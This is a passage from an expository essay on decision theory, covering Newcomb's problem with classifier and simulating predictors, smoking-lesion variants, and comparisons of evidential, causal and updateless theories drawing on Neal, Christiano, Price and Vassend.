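Suppose the predictor fills the box for everyone in the smaller category and nobody in the larger one. She is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%). She can make these rates equal by also filling the box for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger category. She is then right about 77.0% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy these categories allow, but her total accuracy falls from 87% to 77%.

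An accuracy of 77% is far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend taking one box. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken and that many people would take only one.

Finding the class rates takes some deception. People's answers to hypothetical questions don't reliably show what they would do, so the predictor has to watch people who believe they are facing an accurate predictor before she can predict anything. Neal suggests bribing others to testify that her forecasts about them came true. If the records don't support the accuracy she claimed, she claims a different accuracy and starts again with new people. Once the claim matches the records, later participants have good reason to believe it. The scheme would be expensive and unethical, but it needs no new technology.

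### What the participant knows about herself

Overall accuracy isn't enough, because a participant knows things about herself that most other participants don't share. Neal's requirement that such facts make no difference can be written as

P(correct | one box & B) = P(correct | both boxes & B) = R

where "correct" means that the forecast matches her choice, R is the stated accuracy, and B is everything she knows. B includes facts about her deliberation, such as that she is leaning towards one box.

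In the two-category example, whether the requirement holds depends on whether she knows her own category. Suppose she knows all the figures but not which category she is in, perhaps because the categories depend on a gene. The probability that she belongs to the smaller category then rises from 20% to 73% if she takes one box and falls to 11% if she takes both. The box is therefore 77% likely to be full if she takes one box and 23% likely if she takes both, as the stated accuracy implies.

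If she learns that she belongs to the larger category, the box is 13.9% likely to be full whatever she does. Her choice is no longer evidence about the forecast, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes, even though the predictor's overall accuracy is still 77%.

Neal finds this kind of failure in a story that Viger and two co-authors published in 2019 to make fun of two-boxers. On a game show, an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants and is right 99% of the time. A single parent takes one box and wins the million. Cassandra asks the next contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

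The student did nothing wrong, even by EDT's standards, though the story is supposed to make her look foolish. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, and that Cassandra knew only that she was a philosophy student. She can infer before choosing that the box is empty, and leaving the thousand behind would not change that.

To turn the story into a real Newcomb problem, Neal supposes that the student has just started philosophy after a career in military intelligence and has no idea what other philosophy students do. If she considers herself typical of them, her choice is evidence about what they do, and so about the forecast. But she may think few philosophy students have a background like hers. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being able to predict former intelligence officers, so the student would have no reason to apply the 99% figure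 to herself.

### A private trait

Neal works out how much difference such a trait should make. The predictor uses two categories of equal size and is right 70% of the time. The participant knows her category and whether she has a trait that the predictor ignores, such as getting a headache while deliberating. She also knows how common the trait is. Before learning the predictor's accuracy, she treats every one-boxing rate as equally likely for each of the four combinations of category and trait, and treats the four rates as unrelated.

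| Share of people in the commoner and rarer groups | Accuracy she should expect if in the commoner group | If in the rarer group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.725 | 0.662 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.735 | 0.562 |

The figures are the same whether she takes one box or both. In the last row, the weighted average is still 0.7, but neither group should expect the predictor to be right 70% of the time.

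This is because the forecast depends on the rate for the whole category, and the larger group contributes most of that rate. If 80% of people have no headache, a participant without one learns a lot about her category from her own choice. A participant with a headache learns mainly about the other people with headaches, who have little effect on the category's rate. If her group were so small that it had no effect on the rate, she should estimate the predictor's accuracy for her at 50%.

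The 50% figure assumes that the rates for different groups are unrelated. If they were, there might seem to be no real Newcomb problems, because everyone has some combination of traits that almost nobody shares, like the roofer who ended up as the only member of her class. The rates are linked if headaches have some general effect on how people choose, and so does each category. Neal also considers a participant who believes in such links but doesn't know how common the traits are. This participant thinks her group is probably the rarer one, and on average she estimates that it makes up a third of the population. She should expect an accuracy of 0.680, compared with 0.708 if she were in the other group.

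Neal's requirement is also stricter than it needs to be to make EDT and CDT disagree. At an accuracy of 0.562, EDT values one box at $562,000 and both boxes at $439,000. In the most extreme case in his tables, a participant knows her category and already has definite views about what people in each category tend to do. She should expect the predictor to be right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box but only 0.287 if she takes both, so the stated 70% is badly wrong for her. Yet the box is still more likely to be full if she takes one box (76.9%) than if she takes both (71.3%), and EDT recommends taking one box by about $55,000. The disagreement ends only when a participant's choice is almost no evidence about whether the box is full, as with the philosophy student.

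Neal accepts that nobody can guarantee his requirement would hold for real participants. The predictor could make this more likely by keeping her categories secret, or by using narrow ones in which a participant's unusual features might be common. His argument requires only that we can easily imagine a case with no fantastic elements.

### The impersonal Newcomb problem

To show what a participant in such a case should do, Neal reduces the number of categories to one. This gives the *impersonal* Newcomb problem that he compared with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the population is all adults in Toronto. The predictor fills everyone's box if most of them would take one box, and leaves them all empty if most would take both.

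Participants know that the class rate is either R or 1 − R, but not which. Suppose R is 0.8, so that either 80% or 20% of Torontonians take one box, and a participant considers the two rates equally likely. If she sees herself as typical, then after taking one box she should believe that the higher rate is correct with probability

0.5 × R ÷ [0.5 × R + 0.5 × (1 − R)] = R = 0.8

The same calculation gives a probability of 0.8 for the lower rate if she takes both boxes. Her choice is therefore a good guide to whether the box is full, although the predictor has never looked at her. The causal graph is the class-rate graph from the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the box in place of Sue's choice:

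participant's choice ← class rate → contents of the box

Under EDT, one box is worth $800,000 and both are worth $201,000. But the actual winnings look like this:

| | One-boxers get | Two-boxers get |
|---|---|---|
| 80% take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 20% take one box | $0 | $1,000 |

Whichever row is true, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers around them. One-boxers nevertheless expect a much larger payout than two-boxers expect, because people in both groups take their own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

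### Neal's case for two-boxing

Neal uses the impersonal problem as one step in a longer argument that starts with the smoking lesion. Nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke when the lesion works through a craving. He then imagines a lesion that affects which decision rule people use. Everybody wants to smoke equally and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but people with the lesion tend to adopt a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. The agent has no craving that would indicate the lesion before she decides, so the tickle defence doesn't apply, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks she should smoke in this case too.

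Ahmed finds a lesion of this kind absurd. A realistic lesion would make people smoke whether or not they had heard of its link with cancer, so it could not work by changing how they respond to that link. Neal answers with a story in which everyone has always believed in a non-causal link, at first wrongly and later rightly. People who all want to smoke and share the same beliefs can then differ only in the rule they follow. He admits that the story is implausible, but says it is not much more so than the usual one.

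He then argues that the participant in the impersonal problem is in the same position. The unknown influences on Torontonians correspond to the lesion, and the empty box corresponds to cancer. Newcomb's problem with a classifier differs only in that it has more categories and their connection to the participant's choice is less obvious.

Neal illustrates that connection with a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who tend to differ in religion, diet and reading. A predictor with access to church lists, restaurant bills or bowling scores is right 80% of the time. A participant can't tell which of these differences matters or why. But Neal thinks that if she knew exactly how her choice was linked to the choices the predictor had recorded, it would be clear that she should take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible link, he concludes that she should also take both boxes when she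 doesn't know which link is real. He suspects that people take one box partly because there are too many possible links to picture, whereas they can easily picture having a lesion or not having one.

Ahmed's earlier reply, that learning the hidden fact changes the agent's problem, applies to this last step, so the argument doesn't force a follower of EDT to accept its conclusion. She can also reject the argument at the second step and abstain from smoking. The sequence does show how early she has to reject it, well before anyone mentions a mysterious predictor.

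Neal adds that EDT seems to tell an agent to pay for a test that shows whether she has the rule-changing lesion, although she would smoke after either result. The earlier smoking figures suggest the opposite. An agent who abstains without a test expects cancer to cost her about $84,000. If she takes the test she will smoke, and as long as choosing the test isn't itself a sign of the lesion, she expects to end up about $205,000 worse off than a healthy non-smoker. A follower of EDT who foresees this would pay to avoid the test, which is arguably harder to defend than paying for useless information.

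### The argument from riches

One-boxers can reply that they end up richer, an argument known as "Why ain'cha rich?". It has no force in the impersonal problem, where nobody can find a one-boxer who is richer than a two-boxer from the same population. With a classifier, the comparison is closer to the one between nurses from different hospitals. These are the average winnings in Neal's two-category example:

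| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Larger category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers are much richer on average because most of them belong to the smaller category, and the predictor always fills the box for members of that category. A participant who switches from two boxes to one doesn't move into the smaller category.

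Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, takes the argument more seriously but denies that it supports EDT. When both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT and CDT alike take both, and they usually find that the predictor has left the second box empty. Someone who would take only one box even when both are transparent could ask either group why they aren't rich. Greene wants a decision theory whose followers do well in general, and he calls theories with this aim "success-first".

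Greene compares testing a decision theory to testing a drug. An experimenter changes one thing, keeps everything else fixed unless the change affects it, and records the result. If the experimenter changes people's *acts*, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, whether or not the boxes are transparent. If the experimenter instead changes which *decision theory* people follow, and the predictor accurately predicts what each type of person will do, followers of one-boxing theories come out far ahead. Greene therefore thinks the two sides can agree to count only causal effects and still disagree about which kind of experiment matters.

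This works well for a predictor who studies how each participant reasons, but less well for a classifier. If an experimenter persuades one member of the larger category to follow a one-boxing theory, her height, birthplace and brain volume don't change. The predictor therefore still fills her box 13.9% of the time, and her new theory costs her $1,000. If the experimenter converts the whole population and the predictor collects new records, everybody finds a million. Changing theories makes people richer only if many people change together, or if the new theory affects something the predictor uses, such as a participant's answers in an interview. An ordinary participant is like the single convert because she chooses only for herself.

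### Shafir and Tversky's experiments

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested how people reason in both problems in *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992). Their participants played a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas for small sums. In some games they learned the other player's move before choosing. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know the other player's move.

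Some people therefore cooperated even though they would have defected if they had known the other player's move, whichever it was. Shafir and Tversky called this *quasi-magical thinking*, which means acting as if you could influence something you know you can't. Neal uses this idea to explain why people take one box when they don't know what links their choice to the forecast.

The results don't show that these people were confused, though. EDT can recommend this, as it did for the nurse who didn't know which kind of hospital she worked in. To tell a mistake about causes from a deliberate use of evidence, an experimenter would have to find out what the players believed about each other.

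After these games, 40 participants faced a version of Newcomb's problem. The experimenters said that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier choices and predicted this one. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. The experimenters also said that, so far, 92% of those who chose only Box B had found the points in it, compared with 17% of those who chose both. On those figures, the expected value under EDT is 230 points for choosing only Box B and 62.5 for choosing both. Of the 40 participants, 65% chose only Box B and 35% chose both.

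The program didn't exist. Neal also points out that participants had little time to think, and that the difference in winnings was only about a dollar, so they may have cared about something other than money. They may not have had good reason to believe that the program's accuracy applied to them. Ahmed objects that if participants thought the program detected their initial inclinations, and they could feel those inclinations themselves, then taking both boxes would have been the right choice under EDT too.

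The study gives some evidence that a classifier could work. Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that correctly classified 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers from their earlier answers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. Only 14 of them had taken both boxes, so 71% is ten people. But the predictor only needs to be more than 50.05% accurate, and it would be surprising if dozens of choices in similar games gave no clue.

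### A predictor that simulates

Neal doubts that a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time by sorting people into categories. Some participants change their minds because an old memory comes back to them or a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. To forecast their choices, the predictor would have to measure their brains in great detail and simulate both their thoughts and the room they are sitting in.

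Simulating a human participant accurately enough to predict their choice may be impossible. Quantum physics rules out copying a system's exact state without disturbing it, and nobody knows whether a less exact copy of a brain would make the same choices. This difficulty doesn't arise if the participant is a computer program in an artificial environment, because the predictor can run it twice.

Neal thinks such a simulation of a person would be conscious, if it is possible. He assumes *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together and not on what they are made of. The simulated participant would have the same kind of experience as the real one and also believe she was sitting in front of two boxes. A participant who knows how the predictor works can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one.

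This changes what her act can cause. If she is real, her act determines which boxes she takes. If she is the simulation, her act determines whether the predictor fills the real box. The table gives the amount that the *real* participant receives:

| | Other copy takes one box | Other copy takes both |
|---|---|---|
| She is real and takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She is real and takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
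| She is simulated and takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She is simulated and takes both | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking one box costs $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated, whatever the other copy does. If she thinks each is equally likely, the advantage of one box under CDT is

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

She therefore takes one box while following ordinary CDT, without a policy node or shared-computation node. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the calculation. Under EDT, the advantage is $999,000 × R, which is about twice the CDT figure when R is close to 1. Neal explains the difference by the existence of two copies. Under CDT, an agent counts only what this copy's act causes, whereas under EDT she also counts the other copy's probable choice. If both copies take one box, their two gains of $499,500 add up to $999,000.

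The calculation assumes that the simulated participant wants the real participant to get the money. She will probably cease to exist soon after choosing, so she can't spend it herself. If she didn't care about the real participant, she would have nothing to gain in the last two rows of the table, and CDT would again recommend both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who has almost exactly the real participant's thoughts and may be the real participant. Even a little concern is enough if she is equally likely to be real or simulated. She should then take one box as long as she would, as the simulation, value a dollar for the real participant at more than a tenth of a cent.

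The equal chances don't matter much either. CDT recommends one box as long as the probability of being the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001. But if she is certain that the simulation isn't conscious, she can be certain that she is real. Neal then treats the simulation as another way of classifying her, and CDT again recommends two boxes. His result also doesn't show that CDT recommends one box in the standard problem, because there the participant knows that the predictor has already filled the boxes. He accepts that, for this reason, some people won't count the simulation case as a Newcomb problem.

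### Several simulations

Running more than one simulation makes the copies' choices depend on each other. Suppose the simulations vary a little, so the predictor runs three and goes by the majority. The participant now has a 3/4 chance of being simulated, but a simulated copy affects the forecast only if the other two simulations disagree. If every copy takes one box with probability p, the advantage of taking one box is

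−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

When p is 1, this is −$250. The other simulations never disagree, so no single copy can change the forecast, and each has a small reason to take both boxes in case she is real. The formula equals zero when p is about 0.99983. Neal recommends randomizing so that each copy takes one box with this probability, which earns the real participant eight cents more on average than if every copy always took one box. He concludes that it is a mistake to treat the copies as one person who must always act alike, since they do slightly better when they sometimes act differently.

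The formula is also −$250 when p is 0. If all the other copies are certain to take both boxes, this one should too, and the real participant leaves with $1,000. CDT therefore has a second stable answer, as it did in the stag hunt. This answer is fragile, because a copy who thinks the others have more than about a 0.02% chance of taking one box should take one box herself. But it shows that being unsure which copy one is doesn't always lead a follower of CDT to one-box.

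### Which copies belong in the class?

In these calculations, the participant's class consists of every copy she might be. Copies may see slightly different things, so we need to know how large a difference would put a copy outside the class.

Suppose the simulated room has blue walls and the real one green, and the participant knows this. Yudkowsky would leave wall colour out of the description of her computation, but here she can use it to work out which copy she is. If she follows CDT, she takes one box when the walls are blue and both when they are green. The predictor sees the simulation take one box and fills the real box, so the real participant leaves with $1,001,000. Neal makes the same point about any simulation with flaws that its occupant can recognize, and adds that the predictor would then no longer be accurate.

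Clues are rarely clear enough to change CDT's advice. If the participant starts with equal chances of being real or simulated, what she sees must be more than 1,000 times as likely for the real copy as for the simulated one. A faint flicker at the edge of her vision may differ between the copies but provide much weaker evidence than that. Two copies can therefore see different things and still belong in each other's reference class, as long as neither can be almost sure which she is.

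At the other extreme, the copies may be so alike that it is unclear whether there are two. Neal asks whether running the same program on two computers in identical environments produces two conscious beings or one, and whether a barely perceptible difference in colour would change the answer. If there is only one, her single choice determines both whether the box is filled and which boxes she takes. One-boxing then gains her $999,000 under CDT instead of $499,500, so she should take one box either way.

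A harder problem arises when the participant's choice affects which copies see what she sees. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor simulates the participant looking at a full box. The predictor fills the real box only if the simulated participant then takes just that one. If the participant would take one box on seeing it full, two copies see a full box, the simulated one and the real one. If she would take both, only the simulated one does. She can't count the copies who see what she sees before deciding, because the count depends on her decision. Here that dependence doesn't change the best choice, since one-boxing is better whether her chance of being simulated is 1/2 or 1.

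In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, it does matter. Suppose a driver who is 99% accurate meets 1,000 travellers who will pay and 1,000 who won't. The driver takes 990 of the payers to the city, but only ten of the refusers. If a traveller who has reached the city compares only travellers who see what she sees, the payers have lost $1,000 each and the refusers have lost nothing, so she should refuse. If she compares everyone the driver met, including those still in the desert, the payers do far better, as they did in the earlier calculation, so she should pay.

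## Whether the enlarged graphs differ from evidential decision theory

A follower of EDT cooperates with an exact twin without adding a policy node or a shared-computation node to her graph. She needs only the probability that her twin cooperates given each of her own choices. If the extra nodes always led to the same decisions as EDT, they would just be a more complicated way of applying it.

### Two models with the same probabilities

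Suppose Alice is considering two models of Sue. In the class-rate model, Alice treats every rate of cooperation among embezzlers as equally likely. In the shared-computation model, there is a one-in-three chance that Alice and Sue run the same computation, which is equally likely to produce either choice. Otherwise, Sue is 50% likely to cooperate whatever Alice's computation produces.

The Beta formula gives a dependence strength of 1/3 for the class-rate model, and the partial-copy formula gives 1/3 for the shared-computation model. In both models, Sue cooperates with probability 2/3 if Alice cooperates and 1/3 if she defects. The table gives the value of cooperating, then the value of defecting.

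| What Alice does to the graph | Class-rate model | Shared-computation model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on her act (EDT) | $666,667; $334,333 | $666,667; $334,333 |
| Intervenes on her act (CDT) | $500,000; $501,000 | $500,000; $501,000 |
| Intervenes on her computation's output | $500,000; $501,000 | $666,667; $334,333 |

In the class-rate model, no arrow runs from Alice's computation to Sue's choice, so setting the computation's output changes only what Alice does. In the shared-computation model, the output also determines Sue's choice one time in three. Alice therefore cooperates under EDT in both models, but if she intervenes on her computation, she needs to know which model is right.

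Watching other pairs play won't help her, because the models give the same probabilities for every result. Groups of three don't help either. If all three players run one computation with probability 1/3 and otherwise choose independently, both models make zero, one, two and three cooperators equally likely. The models differ slightly for groups of four:

| Number who cooperate | Class-rate model | Shared-computation model |
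|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.208 |

Alice would need records of several hundred groups to tell these patterns apart, and she still wouldn't know where to intervene. Suppose a sixth of the groups hear a briefing that persuades everyone to cooperate, a sixth hear one that persuades everyone to defect, and the rest hear a neutral one that leaves each player equally likely to cooperate or defect. This common cause produces exactly the right-hand column.

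Shared computations can also produce the left-hand column. Suppose the second player has a 1/3 chance of running the same computation as the first. The third has a 1/2 chance of running the same computation as a randomly picked earlier player, and the fourth has a 3/5 chance of doing so. Any player who doesn't share a computation runs a new one that is equally likely to produce either choice. All four then cooperate with probability 0.200.

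To decide where to intervene, Alice has to know how people reach their choices as well as how often their choices match. A follower of EDT doesn't need to know how people reach their choices once she has her probabilities. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out, evidence about what one agent decides here and now is also evidence about what similar agents decide, so EDT recommends the same choice whether she thinks of herself as choosing for one body or for an algorithm.

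### Where the verdicts differ

The next table compares four cases. The agent plays Alice and Sue's game in the first two and decides whether to smoke in the last two.

| Case | EDT | CDT, intervening on the act | Intervening on her own policy | Intervening on a shared computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Weakly similar stranger | Cooperate if the dependence strength is above 0.001 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate only if the chance of a shared computation is above 0.001 |
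| Standard smoking lesion | Smoke if she has noticed her craving, otherwise abstain | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Lesion that affects the decision rule | Abstain if she learns her rule only by deciding | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |

The verdicts for the exact twin are the same as before. The agent's policy has no physical effect on the twin's, but the computation they share determines both choices.

When the other player is a stranger, every source of dependence between the players' choices matters under EDT, whereas if the agent intervenes on her computation, only the dependence that comes from sharing that computation matters. Suppose the dependence strength is 0.05, almost all of it from a similar upbringing, and the chance that the two players run the same computation is only 0.0004. Under EDT, cooperating is worth $49,000 more than defecting. If the agent intervenes on her computation, cooperating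 is worth $600 less than defecting.

In the standard smoking lesion problem, EDT's recommendation depends on the tickle defence. The three kinds of intervention don't require the agent to notice a craving, because nothing she sets affects whether she has the lesion.

### The lesion that affects the decision rule

The tickle defence doesn't apply to the lesion that Neal imagines, which changes how people decide instead of what they want. In his story, researchers confirm the non-causal link between smoking and cancer that everyone already believes in. They also run a trial that assigns people at random to smoke or not, and the two groups get cancer at the same rate. Interviews show no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. Neal concludes that some common cause must affect both the risk of cancer and the rule by which people decide:

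act ← decision rule ← lesion → cancer

Ellery Eells had ruled out this kind of lesion by arguing that a common cause could change a rational person's beliefs and desires, but not their decision rule. Neal replies that this argument works only if nobody makes mistakes about decision theory. People who try hard to be rational still disagree about Newcomb's problem after decades of careful thought, so at least some of them must be mistaken.

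With the earlier smoking figures, 52% of smokers get cancer, compared with 8% of non-smokers, so an agent who conditions on smoking abstains. Intervening on her act removes the arrow from the decision rule to the act, and intervening on the rule removes the arrow from the lesion to the rule. In either case, her chance of cancer is 20.6% whatever she does, so she smokes.

Adding a node for the decision rule therefore doesn't settle what she should do. If she *conditioned* on that node instead of intervening on it, as updateless EDT does, she would abstain, because following an abstaining rule is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion.

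Neal defends smoking by comparing the would-be smoker to someone who notices that the people she considers rational get cancer more often than the people she considers irrational, perhaps because a gene affects both reasoning and health. That person would hardly expect to protect herself by doing something she thought was irrational. The comparison is persuasive, but a follower of EDT wouldn't regard abstaining as irrational.

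"Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs" gives less weight to such cases. Updateless EDT seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined. The paper gives the smoking lesion as an example and concludes that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Agents who follow updateless EDT need only correlations, so they also avoid FDT's difficulty in learning what would happen if a piece of code gave a different result everywhere.

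The versions of EDT and FDT that use observations disagree in a case the paper considers uncontroversial, called XOR Blackmail. An agent fears that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether it does. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true:

- the house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter
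- the house has termites, and she will refuse

If the letter arrives and she follows EDT, she pays, because paying is a sign that her house has no termites. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If 10% of houses have them, people who always pay lose $100,900 on average and people who always refuse lose $100,000. If she follows updateless EDT, she compares these averages and refuses. In this problem, ignoring the letter when choosing a policy gives the right answer without any intervention.

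In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI researcher Paul Christiano also separates these two issues. He places the theories in a box, with updatelessness on one axis and the choice between causal and evidential theories on the other, rather than on a line from CDT through EDT to updateless theories.

### Conditioning on every input to the decision

Christiano thinks EDT can also recover most of CDT's advice without treating causation as a basic idea. In *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, he argues that a causal graph matters to EDT only because it summarizes which variables are evidence about which others. EDT and CDT then agree under two conditions:

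- The agent's beliefs have all the patterns of screening off that her causal graph implies.
- She conditions on making a decision *after receiving certain inputs*, not just on making it. The inputs are everything that went into the decision, such as her observations and desires.

The second condition matters because a common cause can normally affect her choice only through its inputs. Once she holds those inputs fixed, her choice gives her no further evidence about anything that came before it. The remaining dependence runs from her choice to its effects, so conditioning on the choice gives the same probabilities as intervening on it. She can then leave out the earlier nodes, including her own reasoning, which would be far too complicated to model.

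This generalizes the tickle defence from cravings to every input, which might let a follower of EDT smoke in Neal's case. Suppose she already knows that she follows EDT and that most people with the lesion follow CDT. She then has good evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, and smoking doesn't weaken that evidence. But if everyone who knew they followed EDT smoked for this reason, the abstainers in Neal's records must have followed a different rule or not known which rule they followed. Neal leaves open whether a follower of EDT could avoid abstaining through reasoning like this. His example works best if people can learn how they decide only by making the decision.

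A commenter on Christiano's post raises the same difficulty in general terms. An agent may know that her choice depends on certain inputs without knowing their values. If she can't tell whether she has a craving, she can't condition on having one, and she has no evidential reason to ignore what her choice would reveal about it. The commenter calls the post's treatment of this "wrong or at least badly incomplete" and accepts that EDT can reason about causes in ordinary cases. But the debate over EDT is largely about agents with limited self-knowledge.

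EDT also disagrees with CDT about exact twins, as Christiano intends. Even if Alice knows all her inputs and her own source code, she doesn't know in advance what she will choose, and her choice is evidence about what her twin will choose. If she follows EDT and conditions on all the inputs, she therefore smokes but cooperates with her twin. She would make the same two choices by intervening on a shared computation. Christiano says his account of causation is essentially the one in Yudkowsky's manuscript on timeless decision theory.

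The same reasoning gives much weaker support to cooperating with strangers. Christiano imagines two civilizations that meet once through a wormhole, each sending one person to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating gives a player a 1% chance of dying, while defecting gives the other player a 2% chance of dying. A selfish follower of EDT should cooperate only if the dependence strength is above 0.5. Christiano suspects the strength is above zero but may be extremely small, because what a player has already seen, such as other people playing the game, screens off much of the correlation.

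A dependence strength of 0.01 would be far too low to justify cooperating in the wormhole game, but in Alice and Sue's game it would make cooperating worth $9,000 more than defecting. Christiano thinks the effective correlation may be much larger for an updateless agent, because what she has already seen doesn't reduce it in the same way.

### Price's view of causal beliefs

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that EDT can account for causal advice because causal beliefs are a guide to an agent's conditional probabilities. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, bases this view on Lewis's account of chance. According to Lewis, part of what it means for a coin to have a 50% chance of landing heads is that someone who knows this should normally be 50% confident of heads. Price similarly proposes that to believe an event doesn't depend causally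 on an act is to believe that the act shouldn't change the probability the agent gives that event *while she is deliberating*.

Price supports this with a betting game in which chance and evidence conflict. God offers the agent a free bet on a fair coin, with a payoff of $100 for a winning bet on heads and $50 for a winning bet on tails. Satan then truthfully tells her that whenever she bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. The expected payoffs of betting on heads and tails are $50 and $25 if she uses the coin's chances, but about $1 and $49.50 if she uses Satan's information.

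Lewis held that evidence of this kind should override known chances, which supports betting on tails. But if the agent may also decline to bet, Satan's information applies only if she bets, and Lewis's version of CDT uses probabilities that don't depend on her act. Price argues that Lewis's theory would therefore leave the probability of tails at 50% and recommend heads. He thinks it would be inconsistent to follow such evidence when it conflicts with chance but ignore it when it conflicts with causation.

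A follower of deliberational CDT can reply that the bet is free, so she can expect to take it. If she is more than about 34% sure that she will bet, her overall probability of tails is above 2/3, and CDT recommends tails too. Satan's information is also the same whichever side she bets on, whereas in Newcomb's problem the evidence depends on which option she takes. The game therefore creates a problem for Lewis's formula, at least if agents can't assign probabilities to their own acts, but it doesn't show that CDT's followers should take one box.

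Price recommends taking only one box in the classic Newcomb problem. He is willing to describe the problem either as a case where causation works strangely or as an exception to CDT, and says the description doesn't affect what the agent should do. He expects critics to object that this is a verbal trick, and that redefining "cause" can't make an irrational act rational.

Price separates Newcomb's problem from medical cases by asking whether followers of EDT would still do better if people's decision policies were assigned at random. In Newcomb's problem, they would get richer if the predictor could detect the policies, so he says an agent should follow the evidence. In the standard smoking lesion, random assignment would break the link between smoking and the lesion. Price would say that a deliberating agent's act is not evidence of cancer in this case, so EDT, properly applied, recommends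 smoking.

Price's test is useful, but assigning policies at random is itself an intervention on them, and "Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs" recommends the same experiment for updateless CDT. In the table of four cases, the test gives the same results as intervening on the agent's own policy. The agent smokes even if the lesion affects her decision rule. If Alice and Sue are assigned policies separately, Alice's policy tells her nothing about Sue's, so she defects, although ordinary EDT could recommend cooperating. With exact twins, the result depends on whether the experimenter assigns a policy to one twin or to the code they share. Price's version of EDT agrees with CDT in medical cases partly because it uses a causal test to decide what counts as evidence.

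### When it is better to do nothing

Defenders of CDT also argue that EDT can't represent some ordinary reasoning that has nothing to do with predictors or twins. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, gives the example of a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairing computers and has no repair shop nearby. It seems reasonable for her to think:

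- Leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work.
- Trying to fix it will make it less likely to work.
- So it's best to leave it alone.

She can reach this conclusion without exact probabilities. Doing nothing leaves the causal graph unchanged, while tinkering intervenes on it.

Vassend argues that someone who follows EDT can't accept both of the first two claims. Under EDT, the natural way to say that leaving the computer alone makes no difference is that the probability of its working, given that she leaves it alone, equals the overall probability of its working. But the overall probability is an average over everything she might do. If she might tinker, and tinkering would lower the probability, then the overall probability must be lower than the probability given that she leaves the computer alone.

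Suppose the computer freezes in one week out of three, so her experience suggests a 2/3 chance that it will get through next week without freezing. The chance is still 2/3 if she leaves it alone, but suppose it is 40% if she tinkers, and she thinks she is 10% likely to tinker. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 64%, not 2/3.

Vassend assumes only that her other probabilities are consistent with *some* way of assigning probabilities to her acts, so the argument doesn't require her to have a definite probability of tinkering. But Vassend doesn't discuss one exception to the proof. If the probability of tinkering is zero, the average equals the probability given that she leaves the computer alone, and both claims can be true. The argument therefore applies to someone who might still tinker, as she usually might while deciding.

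EDT still recommends leaving the computer alone, since 2/3 is more than 40%. Vassend accepts that EDT can get the verdict right but says a theory of rational choice should also explain the reasoning behind it. A follower of EDT could drop the first claim and say that leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it works above her overall estimate. Vassend replies that she could then no longer base that estimate on the computer's record and would first have to consider how likely she was to tinker with it.

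Vassend's objection is weaker once we identify the reference class that the record describes. The owner has observed weeks in which nobody tinkered with the computer, so 2/3 estimates how likely the computer is to work *if she leaves it alone*. She need not treat this figure as her overall probability, and she can compare it directly with her lower estimate for weeks in which someone unskilled tinkers. This captures most of the original reasoning, although it treats "leaving it alone changes nothing" as a claim about which past weeks resemble the next one.

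### Does choosing a class require causal knowledge?

Vassend could answer that the owner uses causal knowledge to choose those weeks. The owner ignores whether she went to the cinema because she thinks it doesn't affect the computer. Similarly, Vassend describes sophisticated versions of EDT as conditioning "in effect" on *confounders*, variables such as Eells's tickle that create a misleading correlation between an act and an outcome. Like the critics in the dispute over the HIV drugs, Vassend warns that unlimited causal reasoning would leave no real difference between the two theories, since EDT's followers could copy CDT's figures.

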